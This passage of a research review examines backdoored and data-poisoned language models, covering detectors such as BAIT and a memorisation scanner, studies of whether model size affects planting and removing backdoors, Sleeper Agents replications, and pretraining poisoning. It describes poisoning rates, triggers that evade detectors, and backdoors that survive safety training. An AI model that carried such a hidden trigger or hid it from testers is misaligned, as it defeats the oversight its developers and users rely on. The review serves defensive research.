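Here h is the input to the part, the vectors a_i are the main directions in which its original outputs varied, and σ_i sets the strength of each direction. A single direction was enough to bring the score back to 35%, and reducing σ to 60% of its fitted value removed the backdoor. The researchers had chosen σ to reproduce the original scores, so the match alone proves little. When they did the same to an attention part, changing the strengths hardly affected the backdoor.

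They then moved to GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. The payload was toxic text, and the scores below are the average probability of toxicity according to a separate classifier:

| Change to the model | Toxicity with trigger | Toxicity without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Feed-forward parts of layers 2 and 3 averaged out | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Same parts replaced by the simple function, stronger setting | 0.19 | 0.01 |
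| Same parts replaced by the simple function, weaker setting | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Word embeddings and the same parts frozen during poisoned training | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Only the feed-forward part of layer 22 frozen during poisoned training | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The backdoor was more spread out than in the toy models. Averaging out the feed-forward part of any one of layers 2, 3, 4 or 6 roughly halved the backdoor's effect, while changes after layer 8 made little difference. But freezing layer 22 during training weakened the backdoor about as much as freezing the early layers. Freezing any part limits what training can do, so it may work as a defence, but it doesn't reliably show where the backdoor is.

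Li, Song and colleagues found the backdoor in BERT mainly near the top, not in the early layers. The models and payloads are too dissimilar to say why the results differ. The GPT-2 backdoor was weak, with a score of only 0.29, and Lamparth and Reuel caution that their results may not hold for stronger attacks or larger models.

### Does the mechanism look alike in larger models?

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger makes the model continue an English text in French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each of a model's internal vectors with a few features from a large set. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output language. Removing other features from the vectors passed between layers suppressed the switch to French or German, and adding some of these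 features caused the switch without the trigger. The paper concludes that separate features detect the trigger, pass the signal on and track the output language. It predicts that this division of roles will carry over to other backdoors better than the features' exact locations will.

When a backdoor makes a model give harmful answers, the trigger seems to affect whether the model treats a request as harmful. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a harmful request with the trigger produces internal vectors close to those of harmless requests. This fits the idea that such a backdoor mainly stops the model from refusing.

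The attention pattern carries over less well from classifiers to generators. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored generators, including Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. That attention was close to zero when the payload was a fixed sentence, but the separation was weaker when it was insecure code, which has to fit the user's request. In Lyu's classifiers, the other words attended more to the trigger, so a detector that looks for this could miss the backdoors in these generators.

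The findings may still be compatible, because Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over all the heads in layers 12 to 19, while Lyu picked out particular heads. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so attention heads must carry the trigger's signal to the position where the answer begins. A few heads could do this without changing the average much.

Models also vary in how precisely they learn their triggers. In a generator with 270 million parameters, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Three of the trigger's five tokens were often enough to activate it in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini, another small generator, was harder to activate with fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear link between this precision and model size or fine-tuning method. Imprecise triggers make detection easier because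 a detector may not need to recover the exact trigger.

### Why is it harder to search for a trigger in a generator?

For a classifier, a defender can assume a target label and search for words that, when added to a set of clean inputs, make the model give them that label. With two labels, this takes two searches. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that the search must exclude words that naturally support the label, such as "magnificent" for a positive review, because a classifier without a backdoor would respond to them too.

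The same search applied to a generator looks for a trigger b and a payload a that minimise

$$
L(a,b)=\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{m}-\log P_\theta\big(a_t \mid a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},\,x_i\oplus b\big)
$$

Here x_i ⊕ b is a clean prompt with the trigger added, and m is the payload's length in tokens. If the payload has seven tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible payloads, each needing its own search for a trigger. The search is difficult because the payload could be any sequence of tokens, so most of the difficulty disappears when a large generator answers with one of a few known labels.

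In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried searching for the trigger and payload together. The trigger has to consist of whole tokens, so the search can't move towards it in small steps. The trigger also has to work on every prompt and make every payload token probable. They ran four search methods on a backdoored Llama-2-7B, and after 1,000 steps the loss was still about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and payload.

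### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A generator predicts each token from the prompt and the part of its answer it has already written. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training examples contain the same unusual payload, whose opening words appear in almost no other example. The model learns to follow those words with the rest of the payload, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger.

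Shen, Cheng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the probability of the payload's token t, given the earlier payload tokens and an arbitrary prompt. When the payload's wording is absent from the clean data and the vocabulary is large, the bound is close to

$$
\alpha^{(t+1)/m}
$$

where α is the average probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present. For a ten-token payload with α = 0.8, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step after the first token. The poisoning rate has almost cancelled out. The bound says nothing about the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible start. It then extends each one and calculates the average probability of the continuation over 20 clean prompts. If the best continuation scores above 0.9, BAIT flags the model.

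Twenty prompts can give a misleading estimate. In one model, the payload began "We have kidnapped", but after "We" the estimated probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". When probabilities are this close, BAIT looks one token further. The most likely token after "have" had a probability of 99%, compared with 17% for the most likely token after "are".

Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested 153 models. On 122 open models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, while five trigger-search methods averaged 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. BAIT's reported rates imply that it missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. It made no errors on 20 larger models, 12 backdoored and 8 clean, with up to 70 billion parameters.

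The BAIT scanner gave scores above 0.9 to a BadEdit model and to a backdoored software agent, compared with about 0.5 for their clean versions. It needs only the probabilities of output tokens, and it flagged three OpenAI models that Shen, Cheng and colleagues had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Scanning takes longer for models with larger vocabularies, with Llama-2-7B taking about 5 minutes and Gemma-7B about 40.

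All of this depends on a fixed payload. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT looks for a token that leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt. A model that adapts its insecure code to each request may have no such continuation.

### Recovering the trigger from memorised training data

Ordinary malware scanners can find malicious code in a model's files, but a backdoor is behaviour learned in the weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then has it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

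The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and scores each candidate x by adding it to ordinary prompts p:

$$
S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\big(w_1 A_{x,p}+w_2 U_{x,p}+w_3 N_{x,p}\big)
$$

The score is low when attention from the prompt to the candidate is low (A), the model's output becomes very certain (U), and the answer the model would otherwise give becomes improbable (N). The number of prompts is n, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ weight the three terms. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates. For fixed payloads, it checks whether a candidate makes the model give similar answers to unrelated questions. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

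| Model | Payload | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
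| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found the fixed-sentence backdoor in 36 of 41 models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and payload, so the test covers only one backdoor.

The training data made the scanner's task easier too. Half of the examples were poisoned, compared with 1% to 10% in most of the BAIT experiments, and a model may memorise a trigger less well when fewer training examples contain it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, but the insecure-code test works only if the defender thinks to check code for security flaws.

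They also ran BAIT on their own models and reported lower detection rates than for their scanner, for example 77% against 83% on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is doubtful, because 77% is 10 out of 13 but the table lists 12 models. They found that BAIT often gave harmless strings a higher score than the real payload, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious.

### What did the TrojAI programme find?

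IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to develop ways to detect backdoors in finished models. Its teams worked on images and text, starting with tasks such as sentiment classification and later including large language models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a detector built for one domain often fails in another. The general technique may carry over, but adapting it from images to text took the teams significant work.

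Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had reference models to compare them with. It was much less effective on large models, where traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Khilar has since had more success with a method that ranks the vocabulary's tokens by how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to them. In twelve difficult cases, the signal lay in deeper layers. Ranking by word embeddings put the trigger first in eight of these, while ranking by each token's average internal vector across contexts put it first in all twelve.

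Reese and colleagues write that trigger search was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. But they call large language models an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data and an attacker could exploit. A detector may flag such a model even though nobody tampered with it.

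BAIT achieved a perfect ROC-AUC in round 19 of the programme, where the backdoors used fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words as both trigger and payload. The result shows that a detector can find such backdoors in a language model with billions of parameters, but finding them is a much narrower problem than the one that worries Reese and colleagues.

### Which backdoors do these detectors miss?

The detectors make different assumptions about what stays fixed:

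| Detector | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Any | One text, the same for every prompt |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | One fixed string that the model has memorised | A fixed text, or a type of output the defender knows how to score |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's detector for slanted text | A name on the defender's list | Any consistent change of meaning |

A backdoor activated by a topic or a style, with a payload that varies with the request, falls outside all three. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether memorisation would reveal such a trigger, in this case an obsessive way of writing about a series of novels. Only one of 512 free samples from the model related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting, so it is not a full trial of Bullwinkel and colleagues'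 scanner, but it suggests that sampling is less likely to reveal a trigger that has no fixed wording.

Knowing a backdoor's payload helps only a little to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from known payloads and tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as the belief that it is a certain year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

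BAIT might find a planning model's backdoor if the harmful steps are always the same, because the first few tokens would lead the model to generate the rest in any plan. If the model instead adapts the harmful steps to the room and the user's request, there may be no repeated text for BAIT to find.

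## Are larger models easier or harder to backdoor by fine-tuning?

A planning model is likely to be much larger than BERT or GPT-2, so it matters whether size changes how easily a model learns a backdoor. Published results conflict, sometimes within a single paper.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters to follow instructions. In their first experiment, the trigger was a name or phrase and the payload was a positive label, such as "positive" for a review or "not toxic" for a comment. They took negative texts that mentioned the trigger, labelled them positive, and spread them over five of the ten training sets. They then tested whether the backdoor worked on 13 classification tasks that were not in the training data.

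With 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000, the smallest model mislabelled roughly 40% of the triggered negative texts, while the models with 3 and 11 billion parameters mislabelled nearly all of them. When the poisoned examples carried correct labels, the smallest model mislabelled 24.8% and a larger one 55.6%. The larger models also needed fewer epochs (passes through the training data) to reach a given rate. Training for more epochs raised the 3-billion-parameter model's rate from 21.4% after two epochs to 92.8% after ten.

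The second experiment gave the opposite result. The backdoor was meant to ruin the model's answer on any task, including translation and summarisation, by making it repeat the trigger phrase. The poisoned models often wrote only a character or two instead, so Wan and colleagues measured how far the model's score fell when the phrase was present. It fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model.

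That 12-point difference may not mean much, because repeated training runs could differ by more. When Wan and colleagues spread the poison over 18 training tasks, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across runs. With 36 tasks, it ranged only from 42.9 to 46.0.

### More evidence that larger models learn backdoors better

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* compares three generators from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families on four classification tasks. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points the backdoor added to the rate for the untampered model:

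| Task | Number of labels | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 48% (+17) | 99% (+95) | 100% (+97) |
| News topics | 4 | 62% (+28) | 90% (+50) | 59% (+49) |
| Types of question | 6 | 59% (+58) | 37% (+37) | 100% (+98) |
| Encyclopaedia topics | 14 | 2% (+1) | 9% (+8) | 81% (+78) |

The largest model had the highest attack success rate (ASR) on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, news topics, its ASR was 31 points lower than the middle model's, but the backdoor raised the rate by almost the same amount in both. Without the backdoor, the middle model already gave the attacker's label to 40% of the triggered news stories, compared with 10% for the largest model.

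The poisoned film reviews all used one prompt wording, and the test included 12 others. The largest model's attack success rate was above 90% for each of the 12, while the smaller models' rates varied more. A backdoor that works across wordings is more useful to an attacker who can't predict how people will phrase their prompts. But these rates don't measure how much poisoned data is needed to plant the backdoor.

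Larger models were also easier to backdoor in an experiment on open-ended text generation. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tests three attacks on models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The average attack success rate rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. The paper attributes this to larger models' greater ability to memorise backdoor patterns.

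### Do larger models need more poison?

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, concluded that larger models are harder to attack. They used a trigger with two parts, one in the instruction and one in the text that the model had to process. The payload, a fixed emotion label, was supposed to appear only when both parts were in the right places. They fine-tuned three LLaMA models on 16,000 short messages with six possible labels:

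| Poisoning rate | ASR, LLaMA-7B | ASR, LLaMA-13B | ASR, LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.5% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% | 100% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 99.97% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Huang and colleagues read this table as showing that a strong and stable backdoor needed a poisoning rate of 3% in the 7-billion-parameter model, 5% in the 13-billion one, and 10% in the 30-billion one. They suggest that larger models need more data to memorise the backdoor.

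The table only weakly supports that conclusion. At a 1% rate, the smallest model had the lowest ASR, and at 3%, the largest had a higher ASR than the middle one. The case for the 10% threshold depends almost entirely on one result, the drop to 50.3% for LLaMA-30B at a 5% rate. Huang and colleagues averaged three repeats of each evaluation, but that does not show how much the result would change if they trained the model again.

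The unusual trigger may also explain the drop. For each triggered example, the training data contained five correctly labeled examples in which part of the trigger was missing or in the wrong place, so the model had to learn a combination of conditions. Huang and colleagues suggest that at low poisoning rates, a model can give these counterexamples too much weight and start to leave out the payload even when the trigger is complete.

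The false trigger rates for LLaMA-30B fit this explanation. With 1% poison, the model gave the payload in up to 39% of cases where the trigger was incomplete or misplaced. With 5%, that rate was below 1% in every test, but the model also failed to respond to about half of the complete triggers. It seems to have learned the exceptions too well, rather than failing to memorise the backdoor.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a simpler attack, plain data poisoning, reliably planted a backdoor only in its smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters. The attack was noticeably weaker in larger models, especially at 1.5 billion parameters. So a complicated trigger can't explain every result in which larger models seemed harder to backdoor.

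### What happens across many model families?

A comparison of three sizes from one family is weak evidence about models in general. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful.

Only one of their three experiments involved a backdoor, in which the model learned to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and insecure code when it stated the next. The other two used poisoned data without a trigger, to make the models comply with harmful requests or express a political bias.

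Bowen and colleagues scored each model's behaviour before and after training, and fitted the change to the number of parameters N:

$$
\text{score}_{\text{after}}-\text{score}_{\text{before}}=\alpha_s+\gamma_r+\beta\log N
$$

The terms α_s and γ_r allow for differences between model series and poisoning rates. A positive slope β means that larger models change more. After five epochs, β was 0.063 for harmful compliance, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the code backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would gain about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 more, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

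The slope for the backdoor had a standard error of 0.016 and a p-value of 0.13, so the data are compatible with no effect of model size. Bowen and colleagues describe this result as suggestive but inconclusive. Their broader claim that larger models are significantly more susceptible to poisoning is based on the two experiments without triggers.

In one model series, Gemma-2, larger models seemed to be less affected by the poison. Without Gemma-2, the slope for the code backdoor was statistically significant after every epoch except the first. But Bowen and colleagues decided to examine Gemma-2 separately only after seeing the results, so it is risky to generalize from the analysis that excludes it. For the backdoor, they estimated only a 64% probability after five epochs that larger Gemma-2 models were less susceptible. The evidence for a reverse trend in Gemma-2 was much stronger in the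 experiments without triggers.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, might explain the Gemma-2 results. They also note that the smallest Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of similar size. This could make vulnerability appear to fall with size even if the larger versions were not unusually resistant.

*PoisonBench* (2024), which tests poisoned preference data, also finds that the effect of size varies between model families. Larger models were not reliably more resistant.

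The newest of these comparisons found no effect of model size. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger, so an attacker did not need to insert any particular word. They planted the backdoor in Gemma-3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The ASR was close to 100% at every size, and clean accuracy fell by only half a point in the largest model.

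This result shows that even a very small model can learn a trigger that isn't a word or phrase. All four sizes scored near the maximum, so we can't tell which learns it most easily. In a separate test with only 90 poisoned examples, ASR averaged 91.4%, with a spread of 8.5 points. Comparing the four sizes with 90 or fewer poisoned examples would have been a better test of the effect of size.

### Are backdoors harder to remove from larger models?

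A model that is easy to backdoor could also have backdoors that are easy to remove. In the best-known work on removal, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models and then applied safety training, which is further training meant to make a model helpful and harmless.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises two of their backdoors. One made a model write code with security flaws when the prompt stated a certain year, and the other responded to a fixed marker. The payload for the marker was to repeat a hateful sentence instead of answering the user. Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training:

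- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that score well.
- Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them that way.

None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then behaved well when testers used something close to the trigger, so the training looked successful even though the real trigger still worked.

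Bowen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that safety training is less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. From this and their own results, they warn that backdoors may become both easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow. However, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a detailed replication, points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. Their work therefore doesn't show whether size also matters for supervised fine-tuning, the method most later researchers have tried.

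The replication used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and the same kind of hateful payload. Before the attempts to remove the backdoor, every model produced the payload on 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers varied the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and whether the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. They deleted the scratchpad text before training.

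They then tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used answers written in the style of a pirate:

| Model | Answers written after scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
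| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

In both comparisons that used the same optimiser and the same kind of answers, the smaller model kept its backdoor better, even though the researchers used a higher learning rate when trying to clean it than on the larger one. In the second comparison, they had also trained the backdoor into the 8-billion-parameter model on 37 million tokens, compared with 181 million for the other model.

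The replication describes this as weak evidence. It covers only two model sizes, taken from different versions of Llama, and choices other than size changed the results just as much. For the 70-billion-parameter model, whether ordinary training removed the backdoor depended on the optimiser. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite.

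In some of these experiments, the backdoor disappeared only temporarily. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary training, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a single test while it was absent would have wrongly suggested that the training had removed it.

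Other replications had different outcomes. The researchers also examined three backdoored models made by other people and removed all three backdoors with ordinary helpful training, with little loss of ability. They mention further failed attempts to make lasting backdoors, which typically used models of about 13 billion parameters and fewer training examples than the original work. The models' size could explain those failures, but the smaller number of examples is an equally plausible cause.

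An informal one-person replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One epoch of training on 1,000 examples, 200 of them containing the trigger, gave an attack success rate above 95%. Another epoch on 1,000 examples removed the backdoor almost completely at every size. The post suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models.

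That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. The cleaning data appears to have paired the trigger with good answers, which is possible only if the defender already knows the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues were testing whether safety training would work without that knowledge. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama also contradict the suggestion, since that model is barely larger than the largest Qwen model and every attempt to remove the backdoor from one version of it failed.

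Training on ordinary text can sometimes remove a backdoor, even when the text doesn't contain the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, training the 2.7-billion-parameter model on books for 500 steps reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as before the attack. Training on web text reduced it to 13%, and training on Wikipedia articles to 37%. These tests used only one model size, so they don't show whether size affects how easily a backdoor is removed.

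The same paper tested a way to weaken the backdoor without further training. The user puts the trigger into the worked examples in the prompt and labels them correctly. This lowered the ASR more in smaller models, possibly because larger ones rely more on their training and less on the prompt. The result is modest evidence that backdoors in larger models are harder to counteract, but this method, too, requires the user to know the trigger.

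Backdoors can survive safety training in models at the upper end of the size range. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that the attack success rate went from 91.3% before safety training to 92.3% after it in a model with 27 billion parameters, from 87.0% to 86.5% in one with 32 billion, and from 93.3% to 95.7% in one with 70 billion. The models come from three different families, so the small differences between them are not reliable evidence of a trend with size.

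### The experiments side by side

| Study | Parameters | Payload | Held fixed across sizes | What was measured | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, labels | 770 million to 11 billion | Positive label | 100 poisoned examples, ten epochs | Triggered texts mislabelled | Rises, then levels off near 100% |
| Wan and colleagues, any task | 770 million to 11 billion | Ruined answer | The poisoning method | Fall in task score | Smaller fall at 11 billion |
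| *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* | 1.3 to 6 billion | Wrong label | The planting method and its prompt wording | ASR, including on new prompt wordings | Mostly rises |
| Huang and colleagues | 7 to 30 billion | Fixed label | The data set, at each of five poisoning rates | ASR and false trigger rate | Uneven, with more poison needed for a stable ASR |
| Bowen and colleagues, code backdoor | 1.5 to 72 billion | Insecure code | 5,000 examples, at each of four poisoning rates | Change in backdoor score | Slight rise, not statistically significant |
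| Wen and colleagues | 270 million to 12 billion | Wrong label | The poisoning method | ASR | None visible, all near 100% |
| *Semantic Consensus Decoding* | 0.5 to 14 billion | Altered hardware code | The same three attacks | ASR | Rises |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Claude models of several sizes | Hidden harmful behaviour | Reinforcement learning as the safety training | Persistence | Backdoor harder to remove |
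| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | 8 and 70 billion | Hateful sentence | Optimiser and kind of training answers, in two comparisons | Persistence after supervised fine-tuning | Backdoor easier to remove |
| *Sleeper Agents* (2026) | 0.5 to 7 billion | Hateful sentence | 1,000 examples to plant and 1,000 to remove | ASR before and after removal | Little change |

On balance, the results in the table suggest that backdoors are easier to plant in larger models, and none of these experiments shows that size reliably protects a model. The results on removing backdoors are too few and too contradictory to support a trend.

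### Can the poisoning rate explain the conflict?

Wan, Huang and Bowen each trained all the models in an experiment on the same amount of data, so a fixed poisoning rate also meant a fixed number of poisoned examples. Confusing the rate with the number therefore can't explain why they found different trends with model size.

Poisoning rates can mislead someone who compares the amount of poison across papers. Huang's 3% is 480 examples, while Wan's 2% is only 100. A 10% rate in Huang's experiment would be 1,600 examples, equal to almost a third of Wan's training set. Much of this difference probably comes from Huang's two-part trigger and its many counterexamples.

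There is evidence that the number of poisoned examples predicts a backdoor's success better than their share of the training set. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the payload was an agreeable first word in reply to a harmful request. In experiments with training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the frequency of this response approached 100% with between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.5% of the largest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also finds that the number of poisoned examples mainly determines success, including when larger models train on more data.

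The amount of poison can also hide a real effect of size. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ASR depends on the poison count n like this:

$$
\text{ASR}(n)=\frac{1}{1+(n_{50}/n)^4}
$$

Suppose n₅₀, the number of poisoned examples that gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, is 80 for a small model and 40 for a large one. Both models have an ASR below 1% with 10 poisoned examples and above 99% with 400. With 60, the small model's ASR is 24% and the large model's is 84%. An experiment that used only 10 or 400 examples would show no effect of size, even though the large model needs half as many to reach 50%.

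This is probably why Wen and colleagues saw no difference between their models, and why Wan's results levelled off after 3 billion parameters. It can't explain a reversal, such as plain poisoning working better at 0.5 billion parameters.

### Does it matter whether the payload is a label or open text?

Wan's two experiments suggest that larger models might learn false labels more easily but resist attacks on open text. The other results don't support that pattern. Huang's larger models had more trouble learning a label, while the larger Verilog models had a higher ASR on open text. In *BackdoorLLM*, Llama-2-13B had a higher average ASR than Llama-2-7B on all four payloads, and the gap was largest for slanted answers.

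Wan's second payload was also an unusual kind of open text, since the model only had to stop giving useful answers, which a small model can do as well as a large one. The trend might differ for a payload that requires working code, or a plan that fits the user's request, because a small model may be unable to produce it even after learning to recognise the trigger.

### Are planting and removal really separate?

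The number of training steps complicates any comparison of how long backdoors persist in models of different sizes. If a larger model learns a backdoor in fewer steps than a smaller one, and both are trained for the same number of steps, the larger model gets more training after it has learned the backdoor. Its backdoor might then last longer because of this extra training rather than the model's size.

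Evidence is mixed on whether longer backdoor training makes a backdoor harder to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found that it generally does. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* found that 500 steps of clean training were enough to remove the backdoor, no matter how long the attacker had trained the model. A fairer comparison of model sizes would give each size several amounts of backdoor training, then apply the same removal method and check repeatedly whether the backdoor returns.

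The fine-tuning method may also affect which model sizes are easier to backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a backdoor in software agents. LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, failed to plant the backdoor effectively in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The original work had used similar methods on models with 6 to 13 billion. Training all the weights, with half the examples poisoned, gave an attack success rate of 100% in every small model. A researcher who tried only LoRA could have concluded that small models resist this backdoor.

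### Size or ability?

Larger models are usually better at their tasks, so an apparent effect of size may be an effect of ability. On the encyclopaedia task with 14 labels, for example, the backdoored 1.3-billion-parameter model classified only 15% of ordinary articles correctly, and its ASR was 2%. A model that can barely do the task is unlikely to give the attacker's label reliably. On the film-review task, prompts that gave higher accuracy on ordinary reviews also tended to give a higher ASR.

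But ability isn't enough either. On the encyclopaedia task, the 2.7-billion-parameter model classified 87% of ordinary articles correctly but had an ASR of only 9%. The 6-billion-parameter model was 7 percentage points more accurate, yet its ASR was 81%. Something besides accuracy on ordinary articles must have helped the larger model carry the backdoor over to the new prompt.

A model's capability can also affect its score. The evaluator that Bowen and colleagues used for harmful compliance gave higher scores to specific, convincing answers. If two models complied equally often after poisoning, the more capable one would write better answers and score higher. Subtracting the score from before training doesn't correct for this, because a model that refuses a request gets a low score however capable it is.

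One could separate the effect of size from that of ability by poisoning copies of the same model saved at different points in its pretraining. The number of parameters would stay the same while the model's ability increased. If the later copies learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples, ability would explain at least part of the apparent effect of size in these experiments.

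## Does poisoning the pretraining data get harder as models grow?

Fine-tuning data is often small enough for someone to check, but pretraining data contains billions or trillions of tokens, mostly scraped from the web. An attacker can add to it by publishing text online, without access to the model or its developer.

Researchers at first measured this threat by the share of the training data an attacker controls. By that measure, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. The common Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to supply 12 million tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger.

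In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned a fixed 0.1% of the data. Using only clean data, they then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

| Attacker's aim | Trigger | Result after the clean training |
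|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Repeat the user's prompt, which may be private | Yes | Worked better in larger models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Prefer one product, or believe a false fact | No | The slant persisted |

The third backdoor still had some effect, since its trigger often made the model incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models weren't capable enough to learn such a complex payload.

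They then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack by a factor of ten at a time. The backdoor clearly survived the clean training at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. These experiments can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens matters, because every model trained on the same amount of data.

### Keeping the number of documents fixed

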